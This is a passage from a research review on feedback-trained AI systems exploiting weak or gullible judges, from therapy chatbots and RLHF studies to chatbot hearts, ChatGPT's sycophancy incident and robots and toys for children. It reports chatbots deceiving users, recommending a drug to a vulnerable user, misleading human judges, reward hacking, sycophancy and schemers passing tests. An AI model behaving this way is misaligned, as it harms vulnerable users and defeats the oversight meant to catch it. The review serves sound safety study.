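Information about the danger did not reliably help either. The researchers gave a trained therapy chatbot notes stating that a user depended on its guidance and that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies, and in some of them it argued that the doctors were wrong. A system can therefore be given the relevant fact and still do what earned approval in training.

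*RLHS* tests a different remedy, changing what users know when they give feedback. In its main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who could not see the full product details. Training on ratings they gave straight away raised their satisfaction but lowered the real value of their purchases, partly because the chatbot falsely claimed that products met their needs. Training on feedback they gave after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase raised both. A study with human participants also favoured this method.

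This kind of hindsight should help people who would regret a choice once they saw its results. Someone who wants the drug despite knowing the risks may still approve of being encouraged to take it. For hindsight to help a two-year-old, the child would first have to understand that the game caused the simulated cut foot.

### Larger models and other training methods

Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens tested 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026). They reused the therapy, advice and politics settings, made half the users gameable and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

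Larger models became less harmful in therapy talk, where the rank correlation between size and harm was −0.84, but more harmful in the advice setting (+0.81) and in politics (+0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. The correlation approached that of therapy talk only after they had cast the chatbot as a therapist, described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed differences in writing style. Larger models seem to respond more carefully to an explicit warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting a validation-seeking tone.

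The protection in therapy conversations came from earlier safety training rather than size. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no such training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce a harmful reply only if the model already produced it fairly often. Williams and colleagues' method allowed a rare harmful reply into the training data if it outscored replies to other users.

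These results narrow the original finding but don't overturn it. Each run used only 600 conversation openings, and in one mid-sized model harm did not increase for the first half of training, then rose sharply. Harm at the start was a poor predictor of harm later on. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that chatbots could raise their ratings without doing harm, for instance by asking advice-seekers questions.

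### Effects beyond the gameable users

Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits sometimes carried over to new settings. For example, a chatbot trained to give advice lied consistently about bookings. The damage may therefore extend beyond the users who reward it, although the 2% result could suggest otherwise.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on therapy conversations with varying shares of biased users, who gave high ratings to replies that supported harmful wishes. They then measured how often it behaved deceptively on a general test, to see whether the training had wider effects on honesty. With one training method, the rate was 27.9% with no biased users, 30.5% when a tenth were biased, 28.8% at a fifth and 36.5% when all were biased. The overall rise is fairly convincing, but the increase at a tenth is under three percentage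 points, and the rate at a fifth is lower than at a tenth. The results therefore only weakly support the claim that a small minority of biased users makes a chatbot noticeably more deceptive in general.

Chatbots can also exploit vulnerable people without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a business's hidden sales goal, and 12 of them used a customer's stated distress or money trouble to promote it. One of the newest models, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of its replies. Among the nine openly available models, customers who admitted to knowing little faced slightly less exploitation than those who claimed to be well informed. This is mildly reassuring, because a lack of knowledge is the closest of these weaknesses to a child's. However, the models were following instructions, not learning from the customers'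 reactions.

### Do simulated reactions match real ones?

Williams and colleagues argue that at least some real people plausibly give feedback like the gameable users they simulated, and that a small minority is enough. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many such people there are or how consistently they give this feedback.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, real people then compared product descriptions that one of the models wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so training on simulated reactions can produce text that real people like better.

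The check does not show that people were rewarding deception. Misrepresentation in that model's sales pitches rose only from 2.28% to 2.60%, far too little to explain the preference. In the social media task, the same model produced less disinformation after training, but the other model produced more than twice as much.

Most of the conversations Williams and colleagues used were also short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. They tried training over as many as ten steps, but this training was too unstable to produce much additional harm. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about the slow changes in a user's tastes that the theory of influence describes.

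### A gullible adult in place of a child

Researchers have mostly used simulated children to test chatbots rather than train them. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) has a language model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asks a chatbot follow-up questions. Murali, Afroogh and colleagues simulated four age groups between 6 and 17 in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025). For the youngest, they used simpler vocabulary, shorter messages and more random word choice. Four leading chatbots had an average safety score of 0.715 with simulated children aged 6 to 8 and 0.797 with those aged 9 to 11.

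Murali and colleagues claim only that their simulated children are plausible, and they checked mainly that the language resembled real children's speech. A language model that writes in simple sentences still has the knowledge that drain cleaner is dangerous. A simulated child used to rate a robot's actions would need a child's gaps in knowledge as well as a child's vocabulary.

The gullible adults in therapy talk are poor stand-ins for children in other ways. They understand language, say what they want, and have to act on the chatbot's advice before anything bad happens. A robot can push the glass off the table itself, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone. Real laughter is also a noisier signal than a rating of every reply, so the robot would probably learn more slowly from it.

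Some differences make the child's case worse. A toy made for two-year-olds may have almost no users who can recognise the hazards it creates, so the experiments in which every simulated user was gameable are the better comparison. In a family home, a robot could recognise the toddler by voice and height, without needing notes. It could learn to be careful around the parents and reckless around the child, and parents who tested it themselves would see only the careful behaviour.

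A closer experiment could simulate a baby using measurements from real ones, so that no real baby is at risk. For example, the new walkers in the slope study by Adolph and colleagues seldom complained on slopes too steep for them. A simulated baby with those reactions would give a learning robot almost no warning before a fall.

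## Scalable oversight experiments with weak judges

The researchers in those training experiments designed the gameable users to approve of harmful replies. The judges in scalable oversight experiments are instead trying to give the right verdict on whether a more capable model's answer is correct. They may be people with little time or expert knowledge, or small language models.

Researchers mostly take their questions from mathematics, programming, law and reading tests, where they can establish the right answers in advance. They mainly measure the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If a model gets 40 questions wrong and the judge accepts 10 of those answers, the rate is 25%. When developers use the verdicts as rewards, accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a good one, because it trains the model to repeat a mistake.

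### A child who has to hire an adult

Ajeya Cotra explained the problem with an analogy in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult. The child must hire someone to run the company and make the decisions a parent would, such as choosing a school. The applicants provide no CVs or references, so the child has to invent a test.

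Some applicants, whom Cotra calls saints, sincerely want to help. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and schemers want the company's wealth for their own purposes. If the child picks the applicant whose plans sound most sensible, a sycophant with a terrible plan could get the job, because the child can't tell which plans are good. If the child picks whoever makes the most familiar decisions, the company will be run as an eight-year-old would run it. A trial period favours whoever makes the child happiest while it lasts. A schemer could pass any of these tests by behaving well until hired.

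The child represents the people who train powerful AI systems, and the applicants represent the systems that training might produce. The toy robot would be a sycophant, even though it has no wish to please anyone and only repeats whatever got laughs.

Cotra calls the analogy imperfect. The analogy uses a child's ignorance to illustrate an adult's, so it is not evidence about real children. The eight-year-old in the story is far more capable than a two-year-old, and can question the applicants, understand some of what they say and want the company to do well. The story also deliberately leaves out the adult whom most real children can turn to. Cotra notes that people who are more optimistic about AI find the terms "saints", "sycophants" and "schemers" too anthropomorphic. A robot with a few dozen moves certainly has no secret plan.

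### Human judges before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

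For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from visitors to a public site that compares chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
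| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges approved more answers overall, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Their false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the more specialised reward model, and by 18.3 points on programs. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for being correct, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

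The trained reading models invented statistics and quoted the passage selectively. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the judges relied more on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. An earlier version passed 58.3%, but its fault was easier for a judge to find.

### The missing stories

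Wen and colleagues presented this as something that ordinary RLHF can do without anyone intending it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training was not ordinary. They inspected the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the reading model, which left too little text to answer most of the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the passage.

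The reading model therefore often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise one. Training could only favour arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then fixed one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the reward model based on votes. They gave the full passages to both models, switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, and they found no reward hacking.

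In a further run, Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning. This made the model much less accurate, but its accuracy did not fall during training as the reward rose. The missing text was therefore not enough on its own to produce reward hacking, and the older model or the lack of reasoning probably mattered too.

Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that human feedback can reward a system for misleading people. Carroll had also worked on the experiments with gameable users.

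In their reply, Wen and colleagues said that popular training software often cuts long texts and that many companies cannot afford to train on the full versions. They had withheld the passage from the specialised reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but they also call their system a model organism (an example built for study) and accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

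The reply gives a plausible reason for withholding the passage from the reward model. It is less convincing about the reading model, which could do little except make up answers, and the original paper did not mention the cuts. The figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points are therefore poor estimates of the effect of training at a well-run company. But the human errors were real, because the judges had the full passages and accepted more wrong answers after training than before.

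The flaw also makes the experiment slightly more like the toy robot's situation, because the reward model could judge an argument only by how it sounded, just as a two-year-old judges a falling glass by its crash. An important difference is that the robot could have earned some laughter by singing, while the reading model often had no honest way to do well.

### Judges that reward convincing errors

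More recent experiments use language models as judges and show them the whole question. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou made it answer without showing its working, which kept its accuracy low, and trained it to produce answers that its judge would accept.

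The judge accepted 72% of answers before training and 94% afterwards, but only about 20% were correct in each case. So after training, at least 74% of answers were wrong but accepted. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not outpace accuracy in this way.

Using more judges helped less than one might hope. Zhou assembled a panel of three models from different companies, which accepted an answer only if all three models did. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. All three judges tended to accept the same plausible mistakes, so they could not correct one another.

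The difference between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

gap = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected)

so it can never exceed 1 − accuracy. A model that is usually right has few errors to pass off as correct. In a test where the model could show its working and started with 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

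The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the solution and compare, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. Zhou explains that an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

### A weak judge or a clever model?

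A judge might be easy to fool because it lacks ability, or because the model it supervises has nearly caught up with it. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations by training two small models against judges of different sizes, in 12 combinations.

In one case, a relatively strong judge accepted a wrong answer to a problem about three children who had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The judge could see the whole calculation, and every step was correct until the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

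A judge with 1.5 billion parameters eventually accepted 99% of the wrong answers from the smaller model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, up from 45%. With a judge of 7 billion parameters, the rate rose from 16% to 47%. Across all 12 combinations, the model tended to exploit a judge less deeply if the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth of exploitation and the gap between judge and model was −0.30, and its interval included zero.

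Wang had also planned a more direct comparison. A 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the smaller model than a 7-billion-parameter judge was of the larger one. If this gap determined how long it took to fool a judge, fooling the 3-billion judge should have taken at least as long. But the smaller model fooled it to the same degree after about 26 training steps, compared with 90 for the larger model and the 7-billion judge.

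This suggests that the explanation is the judge's own ability rather than the gap, but Wang could not formally separate the two with only 12 combinations. The experiments used small models and one kind of mathematics, and only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised. Judges of about the same size from different families varied widely, so size alone is not a good guide to how reliable a judge will remain.

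### Giving the judge a critic

Debate is one of the main methods for helping a weak judge. In the simplest alternative, called consultancy, a model argues for its own answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. Debate adds an opponent that can point out mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared the two methods as ways to produce reward labels. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge on how well it identified both right and wrong answers, so it could not do well by accepting everything.

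Debate helped in three of the five pairings of stronger and weaker models, raising the score by 7 to 16 points. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Debate had no measurable effect in the other two pairings. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added nothing detectable.

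Elasky and colleagues found two differences between the pairings. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where it did not, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge treated the critic's disagreement as one more opinion to summarise and did much less checking once the critic had joined. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. They also measured the quality of the labels without training a model on them.

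Holden Karnofsky applied Cotra's analogy to debate in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes. Adult A tells the eight-year-old that adult B is lying, and B denies it. Karnofsky thinks it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out who is right. Results from Elasky and colleagues suggest that the answer would depend on the subject of the dispute. The child could check whether a cash box is empty by opening it, but could do little to settle a dispute about accounting rules.

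### Judges who try hard and still get it wrong

People can fail to use help even when they are well motivated. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each person could question a language model whose initial answers were right 75% of the time. After these conversations, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's first answer.

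Half of them also read arguments for both possible answers. The arguments helped when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve accuracy overall.

The second study gave people more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read a model's answer and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Some participants also received a list, written by the model, of things to look up when checking its answer. Participants with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%.

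Researching the model's answer made people more confident in it even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for one of the model's claims became more confident in its conclusion, even if the mistake was elsewhere. Still, the judges' confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

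### How success depends on ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight will work as models improve. They treated it as a contest and used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent at a game wins about 9% of the time. But a model that is 400 points weaker in general may trail by more or less than 400 points at a given game. Engels and colleagues had models of varying general ability play four games and estimated how skill at each game rises with general ability.

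They then calculated the overseer's chances when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, where each trusted model checks a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
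| Backdoor code | Spot a fault that another model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely a success. Recchia and colleagues also note that the debate questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may have done better because they knew more of the answers.

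Engels and colleagues also describe a minimum level of general ability, below which a player's skill at a game does not change with general ability. They give the example of an average toddler, who never wins at chess. Their calculations exclude the range below this minimum, so they do not apply to an overseer who cannot play the game at all.

### When the judge is two years old

None of these experiments used a child as the judge, and most of the methods assume a judge who can follow an argument, wants the right answer and accepts correction. A two-year-old may do none of these things. The oversight failures apply to such a judge much better than the remedies do.

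| Result | What it requires of the judge | Does it carry over to a two-year-old? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training raises approval without improving quality | A consistent error | Yes |
| More judges with the same error do not help | An error they share | Yes |
| Less able judges are easier to exploit | Limited ability to tell good from bad | Probably |
| Committing to an answer first prevents false positives | The ability to find the answer | No |
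| A critic reduces false positives | The ability to check what the critic says | No |
| Arguments for both sides help when the model is wrong | Enough language to compare them | No |

If the judge's ability matters more than the gap between judge and model, as Wang's result suggests, making a toy less intelligent will do little to protect a child. Even a robot with very little skill can learn that a child laughs when a glass falls.

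The limit Zhou derived also offers less protection here. In the maths experiments, each problem needed its own answer, and accuracy stayed roughly constant during training. But the robot can repeat one action all day. Even if 95% of the actions it tries at first are safe, it may settle on one of the dangerous 5%, and then almost everything it does will be dangerous.

Asking the judge to commit to an answer first limits false positives to the judge's own error rate, so it works only if the judge has a reasonable chance of being right. For a toddler deciding whether broken glass is dangerous, that error rate could be close to 100%. A critic could explain that a bright bottle contains drain cleaner, but the child could not check this and might not understand it.

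A further difficulty is that a child's laughter is not a judgement about safety. Recchia's participants were trying to be right, so better evidence could in principle have helped them. But even if a perfectly fair debate correctly concluded that the blanket ride was fun, the robot would still be rewarded for heading towards the stairs.

At the real drop, new walkers made little use of their mothers' warnings, but 18-month-olds followed the warnings when unsure. A few months of experience can evidently make a child much easier to help, at least with a familiar kind of danger.

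Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether a critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge will check the critic's claims. Researchers could safely run a similar test with a child by showing them pictures of a safe game and a dangerous one, explaining the danger, and seeing whether the child then chose differently for the right reason. If the child did not, an adult would need to hear the critic's warning instead.

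## Deployed services, robots and toys

Companies also train products on the reactions of ordinary users. Unlike the judges in those experiments, who were checking test answers, these users are only trying to get something done or pass the time. Most companies keep the details private, but Meta and OpenAI have each described a case.

### Hearts on a chatbot's replies

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to mark it with a heart emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. They argued that ordinary RLHF relies on expert raters who follow written guidelines and may not want what everyday users want.

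Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts anyway, partly because they are easy to interpret and partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. An increase of ten percentage points in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% for thumbs-up marks. This correlation does not show that giving hearts makes users return, since people who already like a chatbot presumably give more hearts and come back more often. Returning is also weak evidence that the chatbot did the user any good.

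The researchers trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, of which 100,000 had one. Every reply without a heart counted as 0, whether the user was bored, was busy or had received bad advice. The joke-telling robot's reward had the same weakness.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot. Training rewarded all three for helpfulness (with a weight of 0.7) and safety (0.3), using reward models based on experts' judgements. The versions differed in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt the chatbot wrote four answers, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. Finally, Han and colleagues tried each version on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

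| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Average helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The two versions trained on hearts received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the first version. The smaller gain is rather uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from 7 to 187 extra hearts per million messages.

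Helpfulness fell by about 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. But if the scores follow the choice formula Lang and colleagues used, with β = 1, a drop of 0.25 means that an expert would prefer the original version's typical answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

Unsafe answers became slightly more common in both versions, even though both had a separate safety reward. The rate was no higher with a weight of 0.3 than with 0.1, so the evidence that hearts caused the rise is fairly weak. Still, Han and colleagues say the method raised hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which seems generous to the version with the largest weight.

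### Needless goodbyes and unwelcome refusals

Users often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the largest weight began to say goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell, and did so again each time the user typed more. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

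This is reward hacking, but a rough calculation suggests that it produced very few of the extra hearts. The version with the largest weight included "bye" in about 20,800 more replies per million than the original. If each of those replies was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer, more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues describe as the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

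The reward model gave lower scores to valid refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot has just turned them down. A two-year-old is similarly unlikely to smile at a parent who takes away the drain cleaner. Han and colleagues tried using a small safety classifier to remove examples of such refusals from the training data, but this barely helped, so they left most of them in and relied on the safety reward.

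The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so a wrong answer about two medicines could score well if its tone was kind.

The three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts, so the comparison is good evidence of how that reward affected a chatbot. Han and colleagues did not report the users' ages or whether anyone was harmed.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

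OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made several changes at once to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

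The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Unlike a missing heart, a thumbs-down shows displeasure, and OpenAI notes that it usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

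An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while thumbs score the flattering reply 0.4 higher. If thumbs make up a quarter of the reward, the frank reply still earns more, because 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 is more than 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. Now suppose another change halves the frank reply's advantage on the main signal, to 0.1. The flattering reply then earns more, because 0.10 is more than 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Testing either change alone would not have revealed the problem, because the frank reply earns more unless both are made.

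OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to go ahead because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Those user trials measure signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product, so OpenAI was testing the update partly on the same kind of signal it had just trained on. If users approve of flattery, their approval will raise both the reward and the test result. Han and colleagues similarly suggest using predicted hearts to help decide which models to release, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

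OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than Meta's of what the reward did, because it gives no weights or measurements and OpenAI calls the explanation an early assessment. But it shows how this kind of problem can pass a large company's review and reach the public.

User feedback also helped OpenAI notice the mistake within about two days. Adults can complain that a chatbot flatters them, and other people can read the conversations and agree. A toddler who likes broken glass will not complain to the manufacturer, because the toddler does not recognise the danger.

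### Video for young children

Recommendation services learned from users' reactions long before chatbots did. Han and colleagues say they took inspiration from systems such as the one YouTube's engineers described in 2016, and they list clicks, views and likes as typical signals. These signals are noisy, but a company can collect them in enormous numbers without asking users for ratings. The YouTube system ranked videos largely by predicted watch time.

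Watch time may be nearly the only useful signal from a very young viewer. A two-year-old does not leave comments or read titles, but she will keep watching a video that holds her attention. Suppose she watches 70% of a four-minute counting song and all of a four-minute video in which someone jumps off a garage roof onto a mattress. She has watched the song for 168 seconds and the jump for 240, so a service that maximises watch time would tend to show her more videos of people jumping off roofs.

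Watch time does not show that a child enjoyed a video. In Tiffany Field's mirror experiment, babies' looking and smiling did not go together, and an older child may keep watching something because it frightens her.

A robot can cause harm directly, for example by pushing a glass off a table, but a video can harm the child only if she is upset by what she sees or copies it. With the jump, copying is the greater worry, because a child who cannot judge heights may think the mattress doesn't matter.

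Outside researchers can count the unsuitable videos that a service recommends to a child's account, but they cannot tell from the count alone why the service chose them. Children may have watched similar videos to the end, the software may have grouped the videos with harmless cartoons that they resemble, or an older brother may have been using the account. The company could distinguish between these explanations by running the kind of comparison that Meta ran with hearts, changing only the weight on watch time and seeing what children were then shown. It would need a measure other than watch time to judge whether the videos were suitable, because watch time is already the reward.

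Optimising for users' reactions over a longer period, as YouTube has explored, could help with videos a child soon tires of, but it would not help with a video of a dangerous stunt that she happily watches every day.

### Robots that learn from children

Social robots are more like the glass-breaking toy, because they have bodies and some of them learn from the child in front of them. Gordon and colleagues' robot tutor learned from preschoolers' facial expressions. *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* (Park, Grover and colleagues) describes a similar robot that told stories. *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism* (Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that played maths games with children in their homes.

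| Study | What earned the robot reward | Children | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pleasant expressions and engagement | 34, aged 3 to 5 | Two months |
| Park and colleagues | Engagement and language learning, equally | 67, aged 4 to 6 | Three months |
| Clabaugh and colleagues | Hard games without too many mistakes, and giving little help | 17, aged 3 to 7 | 41 days on average |

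The first two totals overstate how many children a robot learned from. Gordon and colleagues excluded children who had fewer than three sessions or who did not follow spoken directions in English. That left nine children whose robot adapted to them and nine whose robot did not. Average valence rose by 7 points in the first group and fell by 18 in the second. Most of the difference therefore comes from children losing interest or cheerfulness with the robot that did not adapt.

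The two parts of that robot's reward, engagement and valence, sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the robot yawned, children looked happier but less engaged. The formula gives engagement three times as much weight as valence, so a robot could learn to drop a joke that children liked.

A more serious limitation is that the robot never detected a sustained unhappy expression, so it could not learn how to treat an unhappy child. The children may have been enjoying themselves, but the lack of unhappy expressions does not show that they were safe, since the new walkers in the slope study seldom complained even when they were about to fall.

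The robot also experimented a lot at first, picking one of its seven responses at random 75% of the time during the first session. The worst result in the classroom was a badly timed yawn. If one of the seven responses had been dangerous, random choice alone would have produced it on about 11% of turns in that session.

### Rewarding learning as well as excitement

Park and colleagues gave their robot a harder target. The robot told a story from a picture book, asked questions along the way and then invited the child to retell it. Software sorted the liveliness of the child's face into four levels, n = 1 to 4, relative to that child's own usual range. The engagement score was

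25 × n if the child answered the question
25 × (n − 5) if the child did not

The learning score ran from −100, if nothing in the child's retelling matched the robot's sentence, to 100, if the child reused a phrase with an unfamiliar word and grammar at or above the child's current level. The reward was the average of the two scores.

With this formula, a child who looks thrilled but neither answers nor repeats anything gives the robot a reward of ½ × (−25) + ½ × (−100) = −62.5. A calm child who answers and picks up a difficult phrase gives it ½ × 25 + ½ × 100 = 62.5. Excitement without any response earns a negative reward, so the robot would find it much harder to earn reward by putting on a spectacle.

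The design seems to have worked. On a test of new words, the average error rate fell from 74% to 51% among the 22 children whose robot adapted to them, from 75% to 61% among the 22 whose robot followed a fixed programme, and from 79% to 75% among the 23 who had no robot. Children with the adapting robot also leaned forward more and had higher skin conductance, which Park and colleagues interpret as engagement. Skin conductance also rises with fear, so rewarding it alone would be risky.

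Clabaugh and colleagues left facial expressions out of the reward. Their robot set each game's difficulty from 1 to 5. It earned that many points if the child made five or fewer mistakes and lost that many otherwise. A second reward encouraged the robot to give no more help than the child needed.

Avoiding faces made sense here. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personalized Behaviour Models* that autistic children usually have difficulty expressing emotions, so a robot that learns from estimates of their feelings may behave poorly. The same could apply to any child whose expressions the software misreads, including a baby.

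All the children who completed the maths tests improved, by about 7 points on average. The study had no comparison group, and the children were also in full-time education and therapy, so it is hard to know how much the robot contributed. The seven children with usable video were engaged about 65% of the time. Those best suited to easier games were less engaged, perhaps because the robot needed more than 100 games to begin settling on a suitable level and set them many that were too hard. A company that cared mainly about keeping children's attention might therefore find this kind of reward unattractive.

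### What the robot studies leave open

None of the three studies reported a safety outcome, such as how often children were frightened or hurt. There was little reason to expect injuries, because the robots could not travel around a room and the designers had removed the dangerous options before learning began. The robots chose among remarks and gestures, maths games, or 81 picture books that literacy experts had selected.

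These results are therefore encouraging about learning from children under close control, but they are of little use for predicting what a robot would learn where a child could reach a staircase or cleaning products. Even the reward for language would not help there, since a child can learn a new word from a dangerous game.

The robots also had little time to learn. The policies that Gordon and colleagues measured were still changing after seven sessions, and those that Park and colleagues measured were still changing after eight. Akalin and Loutfi explain that long training tires users and wears out hardware, so researchers often train robots partly in simulation. A successful toy might spend many more hours with one child than any of these robots did, which would give it more time to adapt usefully but also to discover something that the child enjoys and a parent would forbid.

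### Tests of talking toys

The AI toys now causing concern mostly talk rather than move around. Companies sold an estimated 22 million AI toys in 2025, according to *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys* (Spichak, 2026). Many contain a chatbot built on a language model.

The most widely quoted figure on the toys' safety comes from *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American children's media group. Its own researchers tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. These outputs involved self-harm, drugs, mature topics, poor boundaries, risky advice or unsafe role-play. The researchers used accounts with stated ages of 6 to 13. They asked set questions, including some on sensitive subjects, and also talked to the toys more freely.

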